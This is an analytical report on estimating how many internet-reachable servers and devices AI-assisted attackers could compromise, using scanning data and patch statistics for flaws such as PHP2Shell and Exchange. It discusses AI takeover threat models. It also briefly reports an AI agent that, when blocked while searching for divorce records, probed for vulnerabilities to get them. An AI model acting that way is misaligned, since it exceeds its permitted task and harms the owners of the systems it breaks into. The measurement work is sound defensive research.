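# How secure internet-connected servers and devices are, and how far AI-run attacks could reach

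## What has to be estimated, and the terms for it

Most computers exchange data over the internet, and many accept messages from strangers. A machine that hosts a website has to, because anyone may want to read its pages. If the software that handles those messages contains a mistake, a stranger may find a message that makes the machine do something its owner never allowed. Criminals and governments have broken into computers this way for decades. AI systems can now do much of the same work, which lends more support to an old idea in the debate over AI risk, that a single AI system, or a few people directing one, could take over a large share of the world's computers.

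The idea comes in several versions. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* repeats the philosopher Nick Bostrom's description of a superintelligent system that can, among other things, "hack into human-built software across the world". PauseAI's *AI takeover*, a campaign group's page, lists an AI-written virus that uses previously unknown flaws to infect other computers. The popular press took up the idea in 2026. Science Focus' *We could be on the brink of total internet collapse* relied on the AI company Anthropic's statement that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In October it became public that researchers using an OpenAI model had found two flaws in PHP, the software behind nearly 70 percent of websites. Landymore (2026), in *Frontier OpenAI Model Exposes Stunning Exploit That Leaves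 Millions of Web Servers*, reported the find under the line "The internet is in peril."

To judge the claim that "an AI could hack most of the internet", a reader needs to know which machines it covers, over what period, and what counts as hacked, which might include both a defaced home page and a year of undetected control. Once these are specified, the claim is that the number of machines an AI could hack is large, and this could be wrong. The number depends on things people can measure, though they measure some of them badly.

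### The terms

A server is a computer that answers requests from other computers, such as the one that sends the page when somebody opens Wikipedia. A connected device is any other equipment with software and a network connection, such as a home router or a doorbell camera. Either is reachable if it can receive a connection from a stranger on the internet. Wikipedia's servers have to be reachable, but a laptop on home wifi usually isn't, because the router lets in only replies to the laptop's own requests.

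A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software or its settings that lets someone do something they should not be able to do. For example, an office printer that still accepts the factory password has a vulnerability. The two flaws called PHP2Shell, in the programming language PHP that web servers use to assemble pages, are much more serious. They are also useful for explaining the terms, because they went through nearly every named stage in about eleven weeks. Landymore reports that the security firm Calif found them with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model and reported them to the PHP Foundation on 11 August 2026. Wiz, a security firm owned by Google, found them independently and reported them on 24 August.

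Each flaw has a CVE number, which identifies it in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The numbers for these two flaws are CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619. With them, a software maker, a shop owner and a scanning company can be sure they mean the same flaw. A patch is a software update that removes a vulnerability. The patch for PHP2Shell came out on 21 October. To exploit a vulnerability is to use it, and an exploit is a working method of doing so. Matt Suiche of the startup Tolmo said his team had built an exploit for PHP2Shell in less than a day (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*).

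A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before a patch exists. PHP2Shell counts as one if attempted exploitation is enough, since Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the patches. Some machines never get a patch. A product reaches end of life when its maker stops issuing patches for it, as happens to any phone kept long enough. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* lists fixed releases for four branches of PHP and no official fix for branches 8.1 and older.

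A known exploited vulnerability, or KEV, is a flaw that attackers have been caught using. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps the best-known list, the *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog*, which has more than 1,300 entries. One recent addition is a flaw in MONAI Label, a tool for marking up medical images. Amazon says hackers' AI agents found it in 11 minutes (Constantin, 2026, *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says*).

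A compromised machine is one that an attacker at least partly controls. Ransomware is an attack that locks or steals data and demands payment. For example, a dental practice might open on Monday to find its patient records unreadable and a note asking for money. A botnet is a set of compromised machines that someone controls together, and the owner of a hijacked camera may never notice that it belongs to one. *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that operators of a botnet of the Mirai family were attempting PHP2Shell attacks by 23 October.

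An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal with little human help. The goal may have nothing to do with security. *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation* (Sabin, 2026) describes an agent asked to find Canadian divorce records from the early 1900s. When it met obstacles, it tested for vulnerabilities as another way to get them.

### From a count of machines to a count of break-ins

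Five quantities separate "there are a great many of these machines" from "an attacker controls a great many of them":

Machines compromised in a lasting way = N × a × f × e × h

- N is the number of machines of one kind, say all home routers of a certain make.
- a is the share of them that are reachable.
- f is the share of the reachable ones with an unfixed flaw on the day of the attack.
- e is the share of attempts on those machines that succeed.
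- h is the share of successes that give the attacker lasting or wide control. Wide control could mean, for example, the account of a domain administrator, which controls all the Windows machines in an organisation's domain.

Here is one run with round numbers. They are invented, and describe no real product.

| Step | Invented value | Machines left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| N | 100 million | 100,000,000 |
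| a | 10% | 10,000,000 |
| f | 20% | 2,000,000 |
| e | 5% | 100,000 |
| h | 20% | 20,000 |

Multiplying the four shares in the table reduces 100 million machines to 20,000, or one in 5,000, even though no single share is tiny. Compromising 20,000 machines would harm their owners, but it is nowhere near compromising "most" machines.

The factor that matters most here is e. The shares are multiplied together, so doubling any of them doubles the result, and they differ in importance only by how far each could move and how well anyone knows it. e could grow twentyfold, compared with tenfold for a and fivefold for f and h. It is also the hardest to estimate, because it depends on the attacker's skill as well as on the target. If plausible guesses for e ranged from 0.5% to 50%, the result would range from 2,000 to 200,000 machines.

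Even with a perfect success rate, the attacker ends up with only 400,000 machines, or 0.4% of the total. If every success also lasts, the number rises to 2 million, which is N × a × f, and more skill with those particular flaws cannot raise it further. For an attack of this kind to reach more than half of all machines, a × f must exceed one half, which means about 71% each if the two shares are equal. Anyone who claims that such an attack could reach most machines is therefore making a claim about exposure and patching, whatever they believe about AI.

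Each share must be a share of the machines left after the previous step. If 20% of all machines have the flaw but only 10% of the reachable ones do, because owners of reachable machines take more care, then f is 10%. The units must also match. Landymore's 70% is a share of websites, and one server can host many websites, so it can't be used as a share of machines.

The worst mistakes involve the success rate, e. Tech Times' *AI Hacking Agents Reach 69.3% in New Test* (2026) reports success rates of up to 69.3% against 300 controlled servers. One mistake is to treat that value of e, which applies to those 300 servers, as a real-world breach rate, which the article points out it is not. The opposite mistake is to divide confirmed break-ins by all logged attempts. Attackers target machines indiscriminately, so the logs include failures against patched servers. Those failures are not evidence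 about e, which covers only servers that still have the flaw.

The chain also leaves out the many intruders who get in with a stolen password and so don't need a flaw. Estimating these break-ins takes a separate run of the chain, with f as the share of machines for which a working password has leaked.

CISA now uses much the same questions to decide what to repair first. *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that a June 2026 directive tells US federal agencies to patch by real-world risk rather than by severity score. *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* (陳, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese technology site iThome, lists the four tests: whether the machine is exposed to the public, whether the flaw is on the KEV list, whether an attacker can automate the attack, and whether success brings partial or total control. The first test corresponds to a and the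 last to h, while the middle two bear on e. Agencies have three days to patch a flaw on an exposed machine if attackers already use it and the attack either can run automatically or brings total control. CISA's tests rank flaws for repair but don't estimate the number of machines affected.

### Four statements that are easy to confuse

News reports about a flaw tend to conflate four claims: that a machine has a listed flaw, that an outsider can use it, that someone has used it, and that harm followed. The evidence for these claims differed greatly during the first week of PHP2Shell.

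Scanners can often read a PHP version number from outside, so it was clear at once that machines had the flaw. Modat's *Leaked Critical PHP Vulnerabilities (CVE-2026-109618 & CVE-2026-109619)* (2026) counted 4.4 million internet-facing PHP services the day before the patch. Of those whose version was visible, about 79% ran branches that no longer get fixes. But a CVE listing alone is weak grounds for alarm. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, an earlier directive, reported that less than 4% of the some 160,000 CVEs then in the public database had been publicly exploited. It added that many flaws rated "critical" are complex, need special conditions, and have been exploited only in laboratories.

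Whether an outsider could use PHP2Shell depended on the machine. The security analyst Sanabria noted that PHP also runs on twelve-year-old routers and office storage boxes, which he rated as low risk so long as untrusted networks can't reach them. Reachable servers were also hard to exploit. Constantin quotes Thomas Caspers, vice-president of the German cyber agency BSI, as saying, "It seems a little bit more complicated than expected to exploit." SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that by 26 October Adel Karimi, a researcher at Perplexity, had recorded 35 successful takeovers of decoy servers. Karimi had deliberately set up the decoys to favour the attacker, so the takeovers prove that the method can work but are little help in estimating e on ordinary servers. The security firm Trail of Bits had an unreleased exploit that its chief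 executive called "production-grade", meaning that it worked against standard configurations and gave full control of the machine. If that is right, the low success rate in the first week was due more to the limits of the attackers' exploits than to the security of the servers.

"Someone has used it" is a slipperier statement than it looks. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* excludes scanning, security research and demonstration code, but counts attempted exploitation along with successful exploitation. An attack on a honeypot, a decoy machine that researchers put online to be attacked, is an attempt even if the malicious code runs. So a flaw can enter the KEV list without a single real victim. (The older directive describes KEVs as flaws that attackers have used "to compromise systems in the real world", which is stronger than the criteria require.)

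The internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts to exploit PHP2Shell in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, and millions by the next day. A threat-intelligence lab in Delft, using decoys and sensors, logged more than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses. Of those addresses, 171 had gone beyond probing and were sending code. On 27 October CISA gave federal agencies until that Thursday to deal with the flaws, but the extent of successful attacks was still unclear (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*).

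The weakest evidence was for harm from break-ins. On 23 October, the research group Unit 42 linked an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell, but it withdrew the link two days later because it could not confirm how the attacker got in. As of 26 October, SC Media UK knew of no public report of a successful attack on a real target, but said one might have gone unreported. Victims often have reasons to keep quiet, and some don't know they were attacked. The flaws also disrupted services. Japanese banks and airlines took theirs offline as a precaution, and Wikipedia and Steam were unavailable for a time. These outages are disruptions and don't belong in a count of compromised machines.

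### What AI changes

AI may change the speed, cost and success rate of attempts, so e could rise and a small group could try machines it would once have left alone. The number of weak machines, N × a × f, still depends on the owners who connect and patch them and on the makers who write and support their software.

The incidents that Sabin collected fit this division fairly well. The agents relied on stolen logins, exposed access keys and other methods that human hackers have used for decades. Jack Cable, who co-wrote a report on some of the cases, called the hacks "quite rudimentary", but one person could now run them at scale. An unstated assumption in the chain is that the attacker tries every machine with the flaw, which might be possible for software that runs nonstop but not for a human crew.

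PHP2Shell also fits, though less obviously, because an AI model helped find the flaws. They date back to PHP versions from 2004, so for two decades f was high while e, as far as anyone knows, was zero, because no one had a method. In 2026, Calif worked with the model and found one within days, which raised e above zero. The patch could then start to lower f, but only as fast as owners installed it, and branches past their end of life had no official patch.

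## Counting the machines that can be reached from the internet

Estimates of a, the share of machines that are reachable, come mostly from scanning. A scanner is a program that sends a connection request to every address in a range and records which ones respond. IPv4 addresses, the older and more common kind of internet address, are 32-bit numbers, so there are only about 4.3 billion, and a scanner can try them all. Each address has 65,536 numbered ports, which let one machine offer several services. Websites traditionally use ports 80 and 443.

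A scanner first sends a short connection request to a port at each address and records which addresses reply. Durumeric, Clark and colleagues (2025) point out in *Censys* that a reply doesn't reliably mean a real service is there. The scanner therefore makes a full connection to whatever replied and identifies the service from its greeting or its response to a standard request. For example, a mail server that receives a request for a web page returns a mail error, which identifies it.

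Port numbers alone don't reliably show which services are running. Fewer than 3% of services that use HTTP, the web's protocol, are on port 80, the standard port for it. A thorough search therefore has to cover every port at every address, or about 280 trillion combinations. The search produces a list of services, each identified by its address and port, and one machine may have several.

### Who does the counting

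Anyone can run the first step with ZMap, a free tool that can try one port across all of IPv4 in under an hour, according to Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*. The result is a snapshot that depends on where the scan is run from. Wan, Izhikevich and colleagues scanned from seven networks and found that a scan from just one of them missed on average 1.6–8.4% of HTTP machines and 8.3–18.2% of those offering SSH, a service for remote login.

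Shodan, launched in 2009, is a search engine for the results of such scans. It picks addresses at random (*A Continent-Wide Assessment of Cyber Vulnerability Across Africa*, 2023) and stores the greetings that services send back. A user who looks up an address sees its location, owner and software, along with flaws the software might have (*Free Proxies Unmasked*, 2024).

Censys started as a university project with the same purpose and is now a company. It scans the busiest ports daily and all 65,536 about every nine months. In between, it uses statistical models to guess where else services might be. It rechecks each known service at least daily and removes any that has not responded for 72 hours. *Revealing the Black Box of Device Search Engine* (2024) found that Shodan probed services the most deeply of four search engines. Censys says it never logs in, but the paper found that it still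 requested server details from some databases.

The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit, scans the internet daily for particular problems and reports them to the owners of the affected networks. In March 2026, its *Over 511 000 End-of-Life Microsoft IIS instances seen in our daily scans* (2026) counted copies of Microsoft's web server that were past their end of life. This kind of source is suited to counting cases of one known problem, but it isn't a census of everything online.

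In 2024, Durumeric and colleagues, who work at Censys, compared their engine with four others, including the Chinese engines Fofa and ZoomEye and the Armenian engine Netlas. They looked up 10,000 random addresses in each engine, then connected to the listed services to see which were still there.

| Engine | Services listed | Share still live | Live services, without duplicates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
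| Censys | 794 million | 92% | 730 million |
| Shodan | 810 million | 68% | 550 million |
| Fofa | 3.1 billion | 20% | 403 million |
| ZoomEye | 3.5 billion | 10% | 346 million |
| Netlas | 877 million | 49% | 270 million |

The engine with the longest list had one of the lowest numbers of live services. Some of ZoomEye's entries were more than three years old, and over a third of Fofa's and Netlas's were duplicates. The comparison is a company's test of its own product, so the ranking deserves some suspicion, but the main lesson, that the age of a headline total should be checked before it is used, holds whichever engine came first.

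Coverage also depends on the port. Of all the live services that any of the five engines listed, Shodan had 80% on the ten busiest ports but 10% across all ports, while Censys had 96% on the ten busiest and 82% across all. When compared with a separate random scan, Censys' coverage across all ports was lower, at 62%. If the 62% figure is right, the 730 million live services Censys lists imply a total of about 1.2 billion.

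### Why most devices don't answer

There are far more devices than that. Ericsson's *IoT connections outlook* puts the "internet of things" (connected equipment such as cars, appliances and meters) at 22.3 billion connections at the end of 2025. IoT Analytics estimates 21.1 billion. Neither figure includes phones, laptops or other computers, which came to about 10 billion in IoT Analytics' *State of the IoT 2020*. If that number hasn't changed much, the total is now around 32 billion.

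730 million services is 2.3% of 32 billion devices, and 1.2 billion is 3.7%. The number of addresses that answer must be lower than the number of services, since many addresses offer more than one. These percentages compare services with devices and use counts from different dates, so they only indicate the order of magnitude. They also average over very different products. Nearly every public web server is reachable and almost no wireless light bulbs are, so an estimate for one product needs its own value of a.

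Much of the gap comes from address sharing, or network address translation (NAT). A home router has one public address, and the devices behind it have private addresses that work only within the home network. The router records which device made each request so that it can deliver the reply, but it cannot deliver an unsolicited message unless someone has set up a rule for it. Mobile operators do the same for large numbers of phones. *Calcium Vulnerability Scanner (CVS)* (2019) notes that port scanning is useless in most cases for devices behind NAT. An attacker may still reach them by another route, such as taking over the router first. Short-range connections, such as wifi and Bluetooth, make up 17.5 billion of Ericsson's total, and many of those devices have no internet address of their own.

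Firewalls also hide machines from scanners. A firewall accepts or drops messages according to rules, and an office might set one to accept connections only from its own branches. To a scanner, the machine behind it looks like an empty address. But some firewalls block only the well-known scanners and would let other strangers in, so the count misses machines that can be reached. Scanning more intensively doesn't help, because it leads to more blocking. Censys scans from Chicago, Frankfurt and Hong Kong, partly to avoid being blocked.

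Cloud services also complicate the count, because a company such as Cloudflare can receive visitors for many websites at a few shared addresses and pass their requests on to the servers behind them. A scanner that knows only the address may get an error page. Durumeric and colleagues say that most web services respond only to a request that includes the site's name, so Censys collects names from sources such as the public logs of website certificates. An attacker who exploits a flaw in one of these sites through the shared address may reach its server, even if the server never appears in an address scan.

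### IPv6, where nobody can try every address

IPv6, the newer kind of address, is 128 bits long. Google reports that almost 47% of its users connected over IPv6 in February 2026, so a count can't leave it out. But a single home network usually has 2^64 IPv6 addresses. Censys sends about 26.5 million probes a second, enough to try one port on every IPv4 address in under three minutes. At that rate, trying one port on every IPv6 address in a single home network would take about 22,000 years.

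Researchers therefore have to work out where the machines are likely to be. Censys looks up the addresses of names it already knows, which finds servers more readily than home equipment. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery*, searched for the "periphery", mainly the routers at the customer's end of the line. Their method relies on the error that the last router on the way often returns when a message goes to an address that doesn't exist. The error contains the router's own address, so a scanner can find the router without guessing that address.

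Researchers sent probes to random addresses in the blocks that 164 internet providers in 73 countries and regions announce to the rest of the internet. Where a block was too large, they ran a trial scan and kept the parts that responded. They stopped probing any block that produced no reply for two minutes. They found 281.9 million devices in total. In 2021, an earlier study had found 52.7 million devices in the blocks of 15 networks in India, China and the United States. The new scan found 244.9 million in the same blocks.

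The Indian mobile operator Bharti Airtel accounts for 205.7 million of the devices, or 73%. The team scanned only one address block for each of the 15 networks, so some of the decreases they report for individual networks come from the smaller search. The total is best read as a minimum for the networks they chose, and the devices aren't a random sample of the world's routers.

Returning an error also doesn't make a router reachable in the sense that matters here. Xie and colleagues tested eight common services, such as web pages and remote login, and report that 7.12 million devices, or 2.5%, exposed at least one. That figure is too high because it is the sum of the counts for the eight services, so a router that offers both a web page and remote login is counted twice. The number of exposed devices in each world region must be at least the study's count for the most common service there.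 These regional counts add up to about 4.2 million, so the true share is between 1.5% and 2.5%.

IPv6 could in principle have made many more devices reachable from the internet, since it gives every device a public address and removes the need for NAT. So far that doesn't seem to have happened in the networks measured twice. The number of devices in them rose almost fivefold, but the number offering a web service on port 8080 fell from 3.5 million to 78,000. Xie and colleagues attribute this decline to stricter filtering by the providers, which seems plausible, though they didn't observe the filters directly.

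### How a count goes wrong

Some addresses answer on every port with almost the same reply. Durumeric and colleagues found that only 0.2% of the machines in their random scan did this, but together those machines produced more apparent services than all the real ones. For example, if 998 of 1,000 machines offer three services each, they offer 2,994 in total, while the other two, answering on all 65,536 ports, appear to offer 131,072. The researchers removed any machine that gave nearly identical replies on more than 20 ports.

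Honeypots are harder to remove because they are decoys built to look real. When the Censys team put 100 of them online, Censys' own scanners found them all within a week, so decoys do get into the data. An odd mixture of services may reveal a crude decoy, but a careful one has no such sign. The team's decoys listened on ports for a database, internet telephony and Windows remote desktop, all at one address. The share of decoys is uncertain, but even a small share can badly distort an estimate of vulnerable machines, because decoys are often set up to look vulnerable. If 1% of a million listed machines are decoys that all look vulnerable, and the list shows 20,000 vulnerable machines, then 10,000 of those, or half, are fake.

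Scanning services can also mislabel devices. Shodan listed 216,000 devices as running CODESYS, a system for industrial controllers, but only about 2,600 actually ran it. Shodan had searched one port for replies containing the words "operating" and "system". Most of the matches were ordinary web servers, according to Censys's summary of the comparison.

One machine can also appear at several addresses, either at once or one after another. Many home and mobile connections change address, so a list compiled over a month counts the same device again after each change. Finding the same cryptographic key at different addresses is good evidence of a single device, though some manufacturers put one key in many devices. Short-lived cloud servers inflate a list in a similar way. In Padilla's study of servers that connect AI models to outside tools, 41.6% of those confirmed in one run were gone three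 days later. Censys had counted more than 21,000 such servers, while Padilla confirmed 640. But Padilla checked at most 4,110 candidates in any run, so the rest were not necessarily false.

The opposite error is to count many machines as one. An address that shows a printer's login page, a camera and a storage box probably has a small network behind it. A busy website may run on hundreds of servers that share one address, and the scan doesn't show how many there are.

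### Two methods, two machines in common

Barbieri, Conti and colleagues (2020) show in *Assessing the Use of Insecure ICS Protocols via IXP Network Traffic Analysis* that two reasonable counts can differ widely. They wanted to know how many industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as pumps and power grids, were using the internet in north-eastern Italy. For 31 days in early 2020, they sampled one in every 4,096 packets at an exchange point where local networks pass traffic to each other, and found 168 machines exchanging industrial messages. Shodan listed 440 industrial machines in the networks connected to that exchange, but only two of them were among the 168.

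The methods measured different things. A scan misses a pump station that talks to its control room through a firewall, though the station's messages show up in the traffic. Watching traffic at the exchange misses machines that leave an industrial port open but rarely use it, as well as any traffic that takes another route. Barbieri and colleagues saw 72 of Shodan's 440 machines in their sample but no industrial messages to or from them, so those machines were either mislabelled or mostly idle. Shodan's records also showed an open industrial port on 12 of the 168, which is hard to reconcile with an overlap of two, and the study doesn't explain the discrepancy.

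A standard method for estimating the size of a hidden population would give a badly wrong answer here. Biologists catch and mark some fish, catch a second batch, and use the overlap to estimate the number in the lake. Applied to these lists, the formula gives 168 × 440 / 2, or about 37,000 machines, though the two lists together contain only 606. The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't affect the chance of being on the other. A firewall breaks that assumption because it hides a machine from Shodan but leaves its traffic visible at the exchange. Shodan's list is more relevant for estimating a, once its labels have been checked, because it is at least meant to record what a stranger can connect to.

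### Addresses, machines or organisations

Addresses are the easiest thing to count, and two scans by the same method can show whether exposure is rising or falling. Address counts also suit questions about an attacker's workload, since an attacker has to try addresses too. The chain in the previous section needs a count of machines, but converting addresses to machines requires correcting for sharing and duplicates, and that correction is often little better than a guess. Where there is no basis for a correction, it's more honest to give the result in addresses.

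It makes sense to count organisations when studying ransomware, because one break-in can stop a whole company, and when sending warnings, because somebody has to receive them. In October 2024 Censys found control screens for water systems in 268 US towns and cities that anyone could operate without logging in. The utilities worked with the US Environmental Protection Agency and took more than 97% of the screens offline. Identifying the owners of exposed machines is slow, though, and Durumeric and colleagues still list it as an unsolved problem.

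Counting addresses can give a very different result from counting organisations. Suppose 1,000 addresses respond to a scan, of which 600 belong to one large company and the other 400 each belong to a different small firm. A flaw that affects only the large company's equipment exposes 60% of the addresses but only one of the 401 organisations.

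## Finding the share of servers with known flaws

The next factor in the chain is f, the share of reachable machines with an unfixed flaw. For servers, most estimates of f come from the same scans that find the machines. Once a scanner has reached a mail server, it can read the server's software version or send a request that patched and unpatched servers answer differently. The two methods can give different results for the same machine.

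### Reading the version or testing for the flaw

Many programs include their version number in the greeting or web page they send to a visitor. The scanner records the number and looks it up in a list of affected versions. This method is quick, checks for thousands of flaws at once, and needs only an ordinary connection.

The scanner needs the whole version number. Microsoft Exchange, which handles email and calendars for organisations that run their own mail server, has version numbers in four parts. Shadowserver's *CRITICAL*, which describes its daily report on vulnerable Exchange servers, lists version 15.2.1118.15 as open to a flaw from 2022. In that series, patched and unpatched servers differ only in the last part, so a scanner that sees just 15.2.1118 can't tell them apart.

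Version reading overcounts when a supplier fixes a flaw without changing the version number. Companies that distribute Linux often copy a fix into the older version they already ship (backporting), so that customers get the fix without new features that might break something. The server still reports the old version number. If 1,000 servers report an affected version and 300 of them have a backported fix, version reading counts 1,000 flawed servers instead of 700.

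Owners can also block an attack by changing a setting without fixing the flawed code. For this reason, Shadowserver tags some Exchange versions as only "possibly vulnerable" to a 2024 flaw. But these workarounds sometimes fail. The security firm CrowdStrike found a way to bypass the workaround first recommended for the 2022 flaw, so unpatched servers that used it still belonged in the count.

The same method undercounts when servers hide their versions. Klick, Koch and Brandstetter scanned the internet-facing services of German hospitals in 2020 for *Epidemic?* (2021). About 47% of the greetings they collected were empty, and 68% of the Apache web servers gave no version. None of those servers could be counted as vulnerable, even if they were. They may not resemble the rest, since an owner who bothers to hide the version may also bother to patch. Reading versions also misses mistakes in settings,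 such as leaving a factory password in place, which can occur in any version.

An active test sends a harmless request that only a flawed server answers in a certain way. It can detect a backported fix, and it works on servers that hide their version. Shadowserver uses a detection script from Microsoft for one Exchange flaw from 2021, though it bases most of its other verdicts on the software version. Somebody has to write a test for each flaw, and some flaws can't be tested for without risking damage. Tests can also be wrong. A firewall may block the test but let a different attack through, so a vulnerable server looks safe, and a honeypot may give the flawed answer on purpose.

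When both methods are available for the same flaw, the test is usually better evidence about the servers it reached. Whether a version count is too high or too low depends on the product. For Linux software, where backporting is common, the count is probably too high among servers that show a version. Microsoft issues Exchange patches itself, and they change the last part of the version number, so workarounds and hidden versions are the larger concerns for Exchange.

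### Exchange: 85% in Germany, unknown elsewhere

On 11 August 2026, Microsoft released a fix for CVE-2026-62911, a flaw that could let an attacker take over every mailbox on an Exchange server. Shadowserver counted 21,899 servers without the fix on 31 August, including 382 in Australia, according to iTnews' *Hundreds of old, vulnerable Exchange servers remain in Australia* (2026). Help Net Security's *Nearly 22,000 Microsoft Exchange servers remain exposed* (2026) puts about 6,200 of them in the United States and 5,100 in Germany.

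These reports don't include the total number of Exchange servers. Germany had 13 times as many unpatched servers as Australia, but that could be because Australians patch faster or because they run fewer Exchange servers.

A total is available for Germany because its cyber agency, BSI, tracks the country's reachable Exchange servers. On 28 August, BSI said that around 85% of the Exchange servers German organisations run themselves were vulnerable to the flaw. It knew of about 23,000 reachable ones that month, according to *Exchange 2016/2019 ohne Updates*, an article by the Swiss hosting company Cyberdine Systems. Applying the 85% to that total gives about 19,500 vulnerable servers, nearly four times Shadowserver's figure for the same flaw in Germany.

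The reports on the two counts don't explain the gap, but old versions may account for much of it. Microsoft ended support for Exchange 2016 and 2019 in October 2025. On 2 December 2026, BSI gave new figures for 21,500 reachable German servers:

- 36% ran the current version, Exchange Subscription Edition, with the October or November update.
- 4% ran the current version with an older update.
- 60%, or about 12,900, ran Exchange 2019 or older.

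Few people will have installed the old versions since August, so at least 12,900 of August's 19,500 vulnerable servers were probably old ones. That leaves at most 6,600 on the current version. Shadowserver's count of 5,100 would fit if it had missed most of the old servers. This explanation is only a guess from the arithmetic, and the news reports list Exchange 2016 and 2019 among the affected versions.

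BSI's December figures are the better basis for estimating f today. By those figures, 60% or slightly more of reachable German Exchange servers lacked the August fix, depending on how many in the 4% group were still without it. Microsoft offered paid updates for the old versions until the end of October 2026, but BSI found that every visible server on Exchange 2016 or 2019 had gone more than a year without an update. iTnews's inference that organisations on those versions were paying for the updates therefore looks wrong in Germany, at least for the reachable servers.

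### Why SharePoint looks so much better

SharePoint is Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. In mid-July 2026 Shadowserver was tracking nearly 10,000 reachable SharePoint servers, according to a news report collected in Shadowserver's *Media Coverage*. Over 800 of them, or about 8%, were unpatched against two flaws that attackers were already exploiting. By 11 August, over 200 of some 8,500, or about 2%, still lacked the fix for one of the two flaws.

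Time explains less of the difference from Exchange than it seems to. One of the SharePoint fixes was three months old by mid-July, while German Exchange owners had had 17 days. But Underhill (2026) reports in *Microsoft Patch Still Leaves 1,300 SharePoint Servers Exposed* that just over 1,300 SharePoint servers lacked that fix on 22 April, about a week after it came out. If the total was about 10,000 then too, the share without the fix was already down to 13%.

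The end of support probably matters more. In April, Microsoft still supported SharePoint 2016 and 2019, so their owners only had to install an update. Owners of Exchange 2016 or 2019 had to pay for extended updates or replace the software. Those with a recent version of Exchange 2019 can fairly easily upgrade in place, but those with Exchange 2016 must migrate to new servers. Just after support ended, BSI (2025) warned that 92% of about 33,000 reachable German Exchange servers ran version 2019 or older.

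SharePoint owners also had a more urgent reason to act, because attackers had used one of the SharePoint flaws as a zero-day. The Exchange flaw, by contrast, was not yet on CISA's list of exploited flaws at the end of August.

Exchange owners also have reasons to be wary of updates. *Windows Updates Oktober 2026 und Exchange* (Carius, 2026) reports that many Exchange servers stopped working properly after that month's Windows updates. Restarting the whole server helped, but the fault returned some hours later. This fault came too late to explain what happened in August, but an administrator who has been through such an update may well wait before installing the next one.

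Some of the unpatched servers may have no one looking after them. *The Exchange you left running* (2026), a blog post by the company Everywan, reports that a good share of the unpatched servers the company comes across belong to organisations that have already moved their email to the cloud. According to the post, they kept the old server because somebody once said they needed it to manage user accounts. This is one company's impression, and the post gives no count.

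The comparison also mixes sources, with the 85% coming from BSI and the 8% from Shadowserver. Dividing Shadowserver's 5,100 unpatched German servers by BSI's total of 23,000 gives 22% instead of 85%, which reduces the gap between the two products from tenfold to less than threefold. This estimate is rough because it combines two sources, but I would not read the original gap as a measure of how carefully the two groups of owners patch.

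### Web servers past their end of life

Microsoft's web server, IIS, has the largest count. Shadowserver saw more than 511,000 end-of-life copies in March 2026, and for over 227,000 of them, even Microsoft's paid extended updates had ended. The other 284,000 or so could still get patches if their owners paid, but the count doesn't show how many did. Shadowserver gave no total for all IIS servers, so these figures don't give a share either.

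A server past its end of life doesn't necessarily have a flaw that a given attack can use. Rapid7's *For Microsoft Exchange Server Vulnerabilities, Patching Remains Patchy* (2021) found about 84,000 servers running Exchange 2007 or 2010 (27% of all the Exchange servers it saw). As far as Rapid7 knew, the main Exchange attacks of that year affected only newer versions. But the next flaw that does affect servers past their end of life will probably go unpatched.

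### An active test of servers for AI tools

Padilla's July 2026 study covers a much newer kind of server, which links AI models to outside tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Individual developers wrote many of these servers, and a version list is little help with code that nobody has examined before. Padilla therefore actively tested 414 of the 640 confirmed servers and found 68 flaws worth reporting.

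Padilla confirmed 68 flaws by hand, but this doesn't mean that 16% of MCP servers have a flaw, because one server can have several flaws and one flawed package can run on many servers. Padilla also warns that the raw counts from the automated tests are only estimates.

In the study, 380 of the 414 servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth, a standard way of checking who is connecting. They may still have required a login, since a server can ask for a fixed key or password instead, but the paper mislabels this figure once as the rate of "unauthenticated servers". In the only run that recorded whether servers required a credential, 106 of 464 (23%) let a stranger use their tools without one. The share that was open in practice was probably somewhat higher, because some of the fixed keys were blank or easy to guess.

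The tested servers may also be less secure than the rest. Some of the 226 that Padilla left out had gone offline, but others immediately rejected the tester, and those are probably safer than average.

### Why there is no single share of vulnerable servers

News reports often give either the number of vulnerable servers or the total number of servers, but not both. ThaiCERT's *Shadowserver Detects Over 6,000 Internet-Exposed SmarterMail Servers Vulnerable to a Critical Flaw* (2026) counts the mail servers that were "likely" affected but gives no total. For Zimbra, another email product, a worldwide total is available, but the number of unpatched servers is not. heise online's *BSI* reports only that a large proportion of Germany's roughly 1,500 Zimbra servers ran old, vulnerable versions.

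| Servers counted | What was counted | Number | Total | Share | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exchange, Germany, December 2026 | Version 2019 or older | 12,900 | 21,500 | 60% | Cyberdine Systems |
| Exchange, worldwide, August 2026 | No fix for one flaw | 21,899 | Not given | Unknown | iTnews |
| SharePoint, worldwide, July 2026 | No fix for two exploited flaws | Over 800 | Nearly 10,000 | 8% | Shadowserver |
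| IIS, worldwide, March 2026 | Past end of life | Over 511,000 | Not given | Unknown | Shadowserver |
| MCP servers, July 2026 | No credential needed | 106 | 464 | 23% | Padilla |
| SmarterMail, January 2026 | Likely open to one flaw | Over 6,000 | Not given | Unknown | ThaiCERT |
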